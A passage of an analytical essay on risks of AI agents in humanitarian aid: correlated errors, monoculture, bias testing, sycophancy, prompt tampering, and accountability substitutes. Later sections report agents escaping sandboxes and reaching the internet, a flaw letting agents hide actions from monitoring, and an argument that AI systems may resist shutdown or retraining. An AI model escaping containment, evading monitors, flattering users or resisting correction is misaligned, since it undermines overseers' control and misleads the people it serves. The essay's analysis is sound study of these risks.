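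A real agent would be somewhere in between. Suppose the million cases fall into 2,000 kinds of situation, such as a parent asking how to take a sick child across the front line, with 500 cases of each. If the agent gets the cases of each kind either all right or all wrong, the agency should expect it to get two kinds wrong, which is again 1,000 errors.

| How the errors are related (invented numbers) | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors |
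|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in every case | 1,000 | 32 | Practically zero |
| Shared within each of 2,000 kinds of situation | 1,000 | 707 | 13.5% |
| Shared across all cases | 1,000 | 31,600 | 99.9% |

Whether correlation makes things worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of errors. If each error deprives one family of a day's food and has no other effect, the expected harm is the same in all three rows. If the agency's complaints office can correct up to 5,000 errors, independent errors will never exceed that limit, but fully correlated errors will one time in a thousand.

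Correlated errors can also help an agency, for example when a commander would expel it if he discovered even one case in which its agent revealed where his troops were. If errors were independent, there would be about a thousand such cases for him to find, but if they were fully correlated, there would almost certainly be none. The agency is therefore safer with identical copies than with a varied staff who are, on average, just as reliable.

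An authority may interpret identical errors differently from scattered ones. A commander may attribute bad directions from a few delegates to carelessness. But if 500 people show him the same message telling them to avoid his checkpoints, he may reasonably suspect that somebody ordered it, and he may then punish an agency that never meant to take sides.

### Leanings that cancel and leanings that remain

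An agency that wants to stay neutral has to worry about the direction of its errors as well as their number. Suppose each judgement an agent or delegate makes, such as whose account of a shooting to believe, gets a score that is positive if the judgement leans towards the government, negative if it leans towards the rebels, and zero if it leans towards neither. Across all the delegates or models the agency might have chosen, the scores have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ.

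The variance of the sum of n judgements consists of n individual variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of their average:

σ√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The table sets σ at 1 and shows how far an average of 10 or 1,000 judgements typically leans.

| Correlation ρ | Average of 10 judgements | Average of 1,000 judgements |
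|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When delegates' leanings are uncorrelated, one may favour the government because her brother serves in its army, and another may favour the rebels because he saw what the army did to a village. Over 1,000 judgements, such leanings almost cancel. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of 1,000 judgements leans nearly as much as a single one. Each leaning can be split into a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the individual part, so the average's standard deviation never falls below σ√ρ and further judgements barely help.

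Biased delegates are unacceptable even when their prejudices cancel out. Impartiality requires that each family get help according to its need, and a family that one delegate turned away out of sympathy for the rebels gains nothing from another delegate's opposite prejudice. But a government judging whether an agency has taken sides will look mostly at its conduct as a whole, where opposite prejudices partly cancel.

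Even a slight shared leaning matters when an agent makes enough judgements. Suppose the leaning tips one judgement in a hundred towards the government. A delegate who made 500 judgements a year would tip five of them, and probably nobody would notice. An agent that made ten million would tip 100,000. Anthropic has a similar concern about opinions, warning that if Claude nudged people towards its own views, the effect on society could be far larger than if one person did so.

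### The day Grok kept bringing up South Africa

In May 2025 somebody changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and for a few hours it inserted claims about South Africa into unrelated answers on X. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered the question and then brought up attacks on white farmers.

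xAI explained that at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had modified Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its normal review, and promised additional checks. IT-Online reports that xAI also began to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change. It was not the first such incident. As The Decoder (2025) points out, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for biased answers in February too.

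This did not require retraining the model. In an aid agency, a director who wanted thousands of employees to repeat a political claim would have to tell them all, and some would refuse or call a journalist. Anthropic makes the related point that people who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed the cooperation of "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, and that enough refusals could stop them. It wants Claude to regard itself as one or perhaps many of those hands, and to refuse to help such people, as a decent soldier would.

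But identical copies are a weaker check than the same number of people. If each of 100 employees independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an improper order, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent

If 100 copies of a model all respond to the order in the same way, the chance that any of them refuses is only 5 per cent. A developer has to make refusal very reliable in the model itself, because it cannot count on a few copies being more likely to refuse than the others.

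Grok's users noticed the change quickly because bringing up South African farmers in a conversation about baseball was absurd. An instruction to call one army's attacks "operations" and the other's "atrocities" would be much harder to spot in a conversation about a war. Publishing the prompt helps expose such an instruction, if the copies are using the published text.

### The update that flattered everyone

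OpenAI had a different problem a few weeks earlier, when it made ChatGPT too agreeable. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them would have used the new version.

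The behaviour was an unintended result of an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

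By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The copies had all gone wrong within two days, and they were back to normal about four days after the update was complete.

A flattering agent would be a dangerous intermediary in a war. If a commander told it that the enemy was only using the truce to rearm, it might agree that he was right to be suspicious, and it might tell the enemy the same about him. In the scoring scheme above, it would lean towards the government in one conversation and towards the rebels in the next, so its average leaning could be zero. An agency that looked only at the average would conclude that its agent was neutral. Asking people on each side whether they were satisfied might not reveal the problem either, because both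 sides might rate the agent highly, as the users who tried OpenAI's update did. The agency would have to read the conversations to discover that its agent was encouraging both sides to fight.

### Several agencies with the same model

If several agencies use the same model, its errors can also remove the protection people get from having more than one place to ask for help. Researchers call this reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop, which a single disease can wipe out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators who are each less precise.

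In an invented example, two aid agencies work in the same town, where 10,000 families are entitled to food. Every family applies to both agencies and needs approval from only one. Each agency's assessors wrongly reject 15 per cent of the families, and they err independently, so 225 families (0.15 × 0.15 × 10,000) get nothing.

One agency then buys an AI model that wrongly rejects only 10 per cent of families. The number of families with nothing falls to 150, so the agency was right to switch. The other agency sees the same advantage and buys the same model. Each agency now makes fewer mistakes than it did with human assessors, but both reject the same families, so 1,000 get nothing.

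Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that use language models to screen applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, then assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, and 75 per cent would get none. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so these rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

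Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have defended monoculture in hiring. They argued that firms still have to fill their vacancies, so about as many people get jobs, and applicants whom every firm wants can pick the firm they like best. In their simulations, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. But a family gains little from choosing among three identical rations. If the agencies have a fixed amount of food, a shared model may not change how many families eat, but the same families will go hungry whichever agency they ask.

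Accuracy matters as well as variety. In the simulations, the firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models made more similar errors than models chosen at random. An aid agency should therefore not pick a much worse model just because it differs from the one another agency uses.

### Errors that rival models share

Buying models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do, using two large collections of multiple-choice questions. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong options. In the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose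 the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company or shared the same basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option in 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

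If the two agencies in the town had bought models from different companies, each wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of families, only 100 families would have got nothing if the errors were independent. If the models shared half of their errors, 500 would have got nothing. Shared errors also make one model bad at checking another. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded less accurate ones, it overestimated their accuracy, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

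*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about whether an event would happen. It defined error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback.

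Those seemingly high correlations are weak evidence of a shared way of thinking, because the outcomes alone can make errors move together. Suppose two people know nothing about the events and each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1. Both will be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it does not. If half of the events happen, their errors will correlate at 0.75. The pattern of very confident answers also suggests that some of the outcomes were in the models' training data.

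Raghavan and Nikhil Garg, who had both helped to establish the concern about monoculture, later questioned how researchers measure it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that one can call agreement excessive only in comparison with some expected level. A common method assumes that two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ will agree, by being both right or both wrong, with probability

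p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 68 per cent of questions. But if 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are extremely hard, both models may get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Their results then match on every question, though neither has influenced the other and they may share no particular bias.

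Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each model is. They applied it to 72 models in one dataset and 451 in another. Once they accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

A further experiment by Jo and colleagues gave a reason to doubt the reassuring result. When they included only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess agreement, but adding models from other companies revealed a good deal of it among OpenAI's models. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the method treats it as a sign that the questions are hard. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the 72 models had little in common or too much in common for the method to detect.

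When two models wrongly reject the same family, they may share a bias, or the case may simply have been hard. The cause makes no difference to the family, but it matters to an agency that wants to prevent the mistake from happening again. A human assessor who looked at the file would probably have caught a mistake peculiar to AI models, but might well have rejected the family too if the case was hard for everyone.

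### What aid workers have in common

Human agencies also repeat their errors. Because the ICRC tries to behave the same way everywhere, a flaw in its doctrine will appear in many countries at once. Agencies also share mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that being local would keep employees safe.

The correlation between delegates' judgements is therefore more than zero, so comparing 0.03 with 0.95 overstates the difference between delegates and an AI agent. If the correlation among delegates were 0.1, which is only a guess, the average of 1,000 judgements would typically lean by 0.32. That is ten times the lean with independent delegates and a third of the lean with an agent whose judgements correlate at 0.9.

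Some evidence suggests that people vary more than AI models do. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This may not apply to aid decisions, because inventing uses for a brick is very different from deciding whose convoy goes first, and aid workers in one agency share more training than people picked at random.

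A shared error is also easier to discover among humans, because they rarely all follow a doctrine exactly. In Bangui, UN agencies resumed work long before some international charities did, so anyone could compare the results and ask whether the charities had needed to stay away. If all the organisations had followed one model's assessment of the danger, they would probably all have left or all have stayed.

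### Testing and correcting every copy

A model's leanings are correlated across conversations, which stops them from cancelling out but also makes them easier to find. A tester can write pairs of requests that differ only in which side the person is on. In one, a father writes that his son is fighting for the government and has stopped calling, and asks how to find out whether the enemy has captured him. In the other, the son is fighting for the rebels. The tester then checks whether both fathers get the same facts, offer of help and sympathy. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias that compared answers to requests written from opposing points of view.

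The tester needs surprisingly few pairs to measure a leaning that runs through all of them. If the individual part of each judgement has variance (1 − ρ)σ², a test with n pairs measures the shared part to within about

σ√[(1 − ρ) / n]

With σ at 1, ρ at 0.9 and 1,000 pairs, this is 0.01, while the shared leaning is typically about 0.95. Once the developer knows the size and direction of the shared leaning, it can try to correct the model and repeat the test. Delegates whose leanings are independent have no shared leaning to find, so an agency would have to test each of them separately, including each new hire.

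An aid agency should test the agent with the instructions it will actually use, on the war in which it will use it, and not rely on the developer's results alone. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and asks it to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. But the two sides in a civil war may not differ along any familiar political spectrum, and a term that sounds neutral to an American may be an insult where the war is being fought. Anthropic also lets deployers change some of these defaults. For example, a company that runs debating practice can switch off balanced answers.

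Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Suppose again that an agent faces 2,000 kinds of situation and handles two of them badly. A tester who tries 1,500 kinds, chosen at random, has about a 56 per cent chance of finding both. Repeating the same questions will not improve those odds, because copies of the agent will mostly give the same answers. OpenAI's tests failed this way before the GPT-4o update because they measured many things but not flattery.

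Correcting an agent's copies is easier than undoing what they have already told people. OpenAI reduced the flattery in one night by changing a single text, whereas an agency whose 1,000 delegates had misunderstood a rule would need to reach and persuade each of them. But a correction only improves future conversations, and families who have already heard that the north road is free of mines may be on their way. If the agency has kept a record of everyone who asked about the road, its agent can warn them all within minutes, but the commander who controls the road might also want that record.

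## What could replace exposure and local presence

An aid worker's physical presence at a roadblock serves four purposes for her agency. An authority can punish the agency by expelling or detaining her. Her willingness to come is some evidence that she means what she promises. She learns things nobody has written down, such as which militia took over the bridge last night. When she makes a mistake, the effects usually stay in the district where she works.

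An AI agent on a server abroad does none of these jobs by itself. Several substitutes could do some of them, at very different costs, but none does all four. For example, putting up money that an authority can confiscate gives the agent no information about the bridge.

### Permissions that lapse

The nearest thing to a visa for an AI agent would be permission to do a particular task in a particular territory, such as answering questions about clinics in three districts until the end of March. The agent would need an identifier so that people could tell it from other programs. The agency that deploys it could publish a public key and have the agent sign each message with the matching secret key. Anyone could then check that a message about a convoy came from the agency's agent. Each signed message could also include the versions of the model and its instructions, so that people could see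 when either changed, provided the agency recorded the versions honestly.

Such a permission could lapse unless the authority renewed it every week. A commander could then stop the agent by not renewing, much as he might delay a travel permit, without having to reach a server in another country. But if a battle cut his phone line, the permission would also end, just when people most wanted to know which roads were open. A three-day grace period would reduce that risk, but it would also let the agent continue for three days after a commander had withdrawn his consent.

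The threat of withdrawal restrains only those who value the access. It would hardly deter the developer in the earlier example, who has $2 million a year at stake in the valley and an offer of $10 million. An aid agency that ran clinics there would have far more to lose if the commander treated a breach by the agent as a breach by the agency. The identifier helps by showing him whose agent broke the promise, but only if he finds out about the breach.

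An agent also can't easily tell whose territory a user is in. An internet address roughly indicates the country, but not which side of a front line the user is on. To respect a boundary along a river, the agent would need each user's more precise location, and both armies would want a record of those locations.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

A government has already tried to withdraw an AI model from one group of users. At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script calling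 Fable 5 about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers a little over four and a half hours after the order.

An authority that withdrew its consent for one valley could cause the same overshoot if the agency could not tell who was there. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would work poorly for displaced people, because many have no papers and in some wars attackers would use a list of people's nationalities to choose targets.

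The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious example. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company trained an additional filter. If Anthropic was right about the flaw, the case resembles an authority punishing an agency that has kept its promises.

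The episode is also a warning about independence. Even if Anthropic could have applied the order exactly, it would have shut out most of the ICRC's multinational staff. Access returned in stages unrelated to need. The government first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions the continuing risk that the government could turn the models off whenever it sees fit. An aid agency that relied on one American model would face the same risk, as would everyone who depended on its agent.

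### Money as the hostage

A developer or deployer could also put money at risk. Liability law does this by letting injured people sue, but it works only if a court can make someone pay. A family in eastern Congo whose child stepped on a mine after bad advice from an agent would probably have to sue in California or Geneva. Many international organisations are immune from lawsuits, so the family might be unable to sue the aid agency or its staff. An armed group would have even less chance, since few judges would hear its complaint that an agent had revealed its gun positions.

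Insurance makes victims more likely to get paid, and an insurer has a reason to inspect the agent and charge more for a careless one. But correlated errors make the risk very hard to insure. Suppose the million cases in the earlier example are a year's work and each error costs $10,000 to correct. The expected bill is $10 million a year, but if errors are fully correlated, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand. An insurer that limited its cover to $100 million would pay each victim 1 per cent of the loss in that year.

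A deposit, or bond, suits the humanitarian bargain better, because nobody has to win a lawsuit in the developer's home country. The developer hands over a sum B in advance and loses it if it breaks its promise. If L is what it would lose anyway, the condition for restraint becomes

G ≤ q × (L + B)

so the deposit has to be at least

B = G/q − L

The developer who was offered $10 million to spy, with a one-in-four chance of being caught and $12 million to lose, would need to deposit $28 million. If the chance of being caught were only one in ten, the deposit would have to be $88 million. Better inspection is therefore worth a good deal of money to an honest developer, because it lowers the deposit required.

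A deposit can also show sincerity, because a developer that plans to cheat is more likely to lose it. This only works if the judge is accurate. If the judge wrongly confiscates an honest developer's deposit in one year out of twenty, behaving well does less to protect the deposit, so the necessary amount rises to $38 million. An honest developer could then expect to lose $1.9 million a year to mistakes, which is nearly everything it earns in the valley, so it would probably stay away.

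The armed group should not hold the money, because it would then gain by claiming a breach. Williamson advised choosing a hostage that the holder cannot use. A bank in a third country could keep the deposit, a panel accepted by both sides could decide on breaches, and any forfeited money could go to a hospital. This arrangement would also avoid paying a group that counter-terrorism laws forbid anyone to fund. The deposit must be the developer's own money. If a donor government paid it, the developer would have nothing to lose, and the commander would wonder what the donor wanted.

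### A representative within reach

The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before they put a model on the EU market. Developers that publish their models under free licences are mostly exempt. The representative, who may be a person or a firm, keeps the model's technical documentation for regulators and answers their questions. If the developer breaks its obligations, the representative must give up the mandate and tell the regulator why.

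An aid agency or a developer could name a similar person for each authority in a war. Without one, a commander with a complaint about an AI agent would have even less idea whom to contact than OpenAI did when it reported the Medicare breach to a public email address. A representative who lived in the area would also hear about the bridge.

But a representative in Sanaa could be imprisoned, while one in Brussels would probably face nothing worse than a fine and some unpleasant meetings. Russian agents got an opposition app removed within hours by pressuring a single Google executive in Moscow. An armed group with power over a representative would regain its old means of punishment, but only because someone was in danger again. That person would probably be a local lawyer or aid worker who had not written any of the agent's instructions.

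If a local representative can change the agent's answers, a militiaman can force her to, just as he could force a clerk who keeps a food list. It is probably safest to place the representative in a neighbouring country that both sides can visit, and to let her suspend the agent in one district but not alter its answers or open its records. She could still receive complaints and explain decisions, and she would be of little use as a hostage, but she would know less about the district. The agency would also lose some of the local authority's trust in exchange for not exposing anyone to imprisonment.

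### Giving the agent something to lose

All these measures put pressure on people or companies. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law deal directly with future AI systems by letting them make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Their concern is violent conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, not aid work. Artificial general intelligence here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans of their own.

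Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A company with a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to shut it down or retrain it if it can have one that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first. They think a legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, because the system could not trust people to keep honouring it and because the right would benefit the system only at people's expense.

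Trade is different because both sides gain. People might give the system computing power for its own purposes in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and a long series of them may be worth more to both sides than a victory that ends the trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which are not human and whose goals do not always match the public's.

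They also explain why punishment alone would achieve little. A system that expects people to turn it off anyway loses hardly anything more by misbehaving. One can put this into the condition for restraint. If s is the chance that the agent will be shut down regardless of how it behaves, any property it forfeits would have been useless to it with that probability, and the condition becomes

G ≤ (1 − s) × q × L

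If q is 0.25 and L is 100, the expected loss is 25 for an agent that would otherwise stay in use. For an agent with a 90 per cent chance of being shut down anyway, it is 2.5. Developers replace their models every few months, so the expected loss for an aid agency's agent would be close to the lower figure.

A more basic objection to fining such an agent is that a fine deters only someone who cares about losing the money. An agent may imitate people in writing that it would hate to lose its computing time, even though the loss has no effect on what it does next. An agency could test this by giving the agent accounts of different sizes and checking whether it leaked fewer locations when it had more to lose. Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to systems that plan strategically and have goals at odds with ours. They cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change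 their goals, so the assumption isn't pure speculation.

An aid agency should not want an agent that keeps its promises because it fears losing computing time. If the agent valued computing time that much, somebody could offer it more to break a promise. The agency would also need to decide whether a thousand copies shared one account, and the developer could always refill it. An agent with its own wealth to protect is also harder to reconcile with independence than one that wants nothing.

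### Starting in a few districts

Deposits and fines may make a developer more careful, but they do nothing to stop a mistake from spreading. A staged release does, by giving a new version of the agent to a few districts before the rest. Suppose a flaw affects 1 conversation in 1,000, and 1 in 50 of the people affected complains. After 100,000 conversations, the chance of at least one complaint is

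1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

By then about 100 people will have received the bad answer. If the agency had released the version everywhere and held a million conversations in the same period, about 1,000 people would have received it.

AI companies already release models in stages, though usually by type of user rather than by region. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model first runs in isolated research systems, then does practical work for employees, and finally becomes available to outsiders, with a safety review required before each new stage. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under this approach. These reviews can find general faults, but OpenAI's employees in San Francisco are unlikely to notice local errors, such as an agent having the wrong name for a checkpoint in Darfur.

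*How AI learns, and what it misses* (Haas, 2025) explains why such gaps are likely. Training data tends to cover places with good internet connections, media attention and donor-funded projects. A model may learn to associate urgency with how often a place appears in the data, and then overlook a worse emergency in a place that rarely appears. Parties to a conflict also shape what outsiders can read about it. People who distrust the system will stop using it, which leaves the agency with less information to improve it. Local testers in each pilot district could catch some of these problems, as long as the agency pays them and accepts that they face the dangers local staff have always faced.

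A pilot also has to be fair to both sides. If all the first districts are on the government's side, the rebels may complain of favouritism if the new version works, and the government may complain of being experimented on if it fails. The agency could pair districts from the two sides and draw lots to decide which pairs go first. People in the other districts would have to wait for any improvement and would get somewhat different answers in the meantime.

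### More than one model

An agency could also use several models from different developers, but this helps less than hoped because these models share many errors. If different models talk to different commanders, the agency loses the consistency that makes an agent credible to all of them. It would do better to have one model answer and another check the answer, with a person deciding whenever they disagree. That person has to be available when the question comes in.

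A second model can also serve as a spare. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, the error message in Willison's log included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. An agency that depended on one company might have no such fallback next time, and an American order could apply to several American companies at once. The agency could keep a smaller, openly available model on its own computers. No foreign government could then switch it off remotely, but nobody could recall it if researchers discovered a dangerous fault, and the agency would have to install every correction itself.

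### Switching a model off everywhere

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

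OpenAI spent the time trying to break its own defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its training systems off from the internet. Outsiders have a harder time knowing whether the fixes are enough. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

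The pause is a good example of a company stopping to look for the cause of a problem, but not of a model disappearing from public use. OpenAI resumed training and its own internal use of the models. A two-week pause in the summer was also partial, with smaller training runs and work on customer products continuing (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The Fable 5 order is a better example of how a worldwide suspension affects users.

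Before suspending an AI agent, an aid agency would have to weigh the harm this would prevent against the help it would interrupt. Suppose the agent saves 20 people a day from serious harm, for instance by directing them to a hospital that is still open. A new flaw seriously harms five people a day, all in one region that accounts for a tenth of the agent's conversations. Suspending the agent only in that region would protect those five people as well as suspending it everywhere would, but about two people a day would lose its help instead of 20.

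On the first day, the agency will probably not know that the flaw is confined to one region. It may then be right to suspend the agent everywhere for a few hours while people read the conversations, then restore it region by region. In the meantime, the people who relied on it need a substitute, such as a recorded list of open clinics or a telephone line answered by a person. If the agency closed its telephone line when it introduced the agent, suspension is much more dangerous, so the agency may hesitate to do it.

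Suspension also gives a local commander very little power, because only the developer, the deployer or a government with authority over them can order it.

### A human negotiator with an AI assistant

The remaining option is to leave the talking to people who can be expelled or arrested, and to use AI to help them prepare. The ICRC's current approach to AI is compatible with this. According to Haas, who worked in its data protection office, the ICRC has internal guidelines and an AI policy aimed at responsible use. In August 2025 the ICRC was considering Meditron, a medical language model, for health workers in places with little access to medical knowledge. Haas argues that agencies should compare an AI system with the help that would otherwise be available, rather than with a perfect system. The same post warns that neutrality may suffer when an agency shares data with a company that also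 works for armies or intelligence services.

The most direct evidence on negotiation comes from *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, by Ma, Su and colleagues (2024). They gave GPT-4 material from two real cases, with the names removed, and had it fill in three forms that humanitarian negotiators use to prepare. One lists what the parties agree on and what they dispute, another sets out the motives and values behind the other side's position, and the third maps who has influence over whom. GPT-4 took seconds to fill in forms of a kind that took negotiators a week or more.

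The researchers ran the model 30 times on each case, converted the results into lists of numbers, and compared them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. The answers on the first two forms scored about 0.98 against one another. In one case, they scored 0.93 and 0.92 against forms that experienced negotiators had filled in. The maps of influence varied more, with some pairs scoring as low as 0.77.

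Ma and colleagues are too generous in taking this as evidence that the model was about as accurate as the negotiators. Two summaries of the same talks can use nearly the same words and score very well even if one reports that the commander agreed to the convoy and the other that he refused. The high scores across 30 runs only show that the model gives consistent results, and it would score just as well if it made the same mistake every time.

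The interviews are more informative. Thirteen experienced negotiators watched a video of the tool. They thought it could help them read long documents quickly and suggest arguments they had not considered, and some already used ChatGPT at work. They worried about confidentiality, Western bias, invented facts and colleagues who would stop doing their own analysis. One said the key part of the job was touring the region and meeting different groups, which no form can replace. A second study, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024), adds that summaries by language models may miss important subtext, and that most research on AI in negotiation concerns other settings, such as contracts in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

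Both studies are from 2024, and models have become much more capable since. Better models may invent fewer facts, but people may check their work even less, and data sent to a foreign server is still not confidential. To protect confidentiality, Ma and colleagues suggest running models on an organisation's own computers. This would also help at the roadblock, where a commander may reasonably ask whether the delegate's laptop is sending his words to an American company.

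A human negotiator with an AI assistant keeps most of what exposure and presence contribute. The authorities can still expel her, and she can still see who controls a bridge. But her mistakes may no longer be confined to one place. If every delegate prepares with the same model, and the model is wrong about an armed group's motives, they may all make the same mistake. The ICRC could ask delegates to write down their own view before they consult the assistant, which would take perhaps an hour and preserve some independent judgement.

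This arrangement also does not remove the danger, including the risk of detention, and it does not help people in areas that admit no aid workers. In those areas, an agent with a permission that expires, a deposit and a representative across the border may be the best an agency can do.

| Substitute | Makes punishment possible | Shows sincerity | Supplies local knowledge | Keeps a mistake in one place |
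|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsing permission with an identifier | If the deployer values access | Slightly | No | Partly, by stopping one district |
| Liability and insurance | Where courts can enforce it | Slightly | No | No |
| Deposit held by a third party | If it is large enough | Yes, if the judge is accurate | No | No |
| Representative in the area | Yes, by endangering a person | Slightly | Some | No |
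| Assets owned by the agent | Only if it cares about losing them | No | No | No |
| Staged release by district | No | No | Some, from local testers | Yes, for new mistakes |
| Several models | No | No | No | Partly |
| Worldwide suspension | Not by a local authority | No | No | No, but it stops the mistake |
| Human negotiator with an AI assistant | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Partly |
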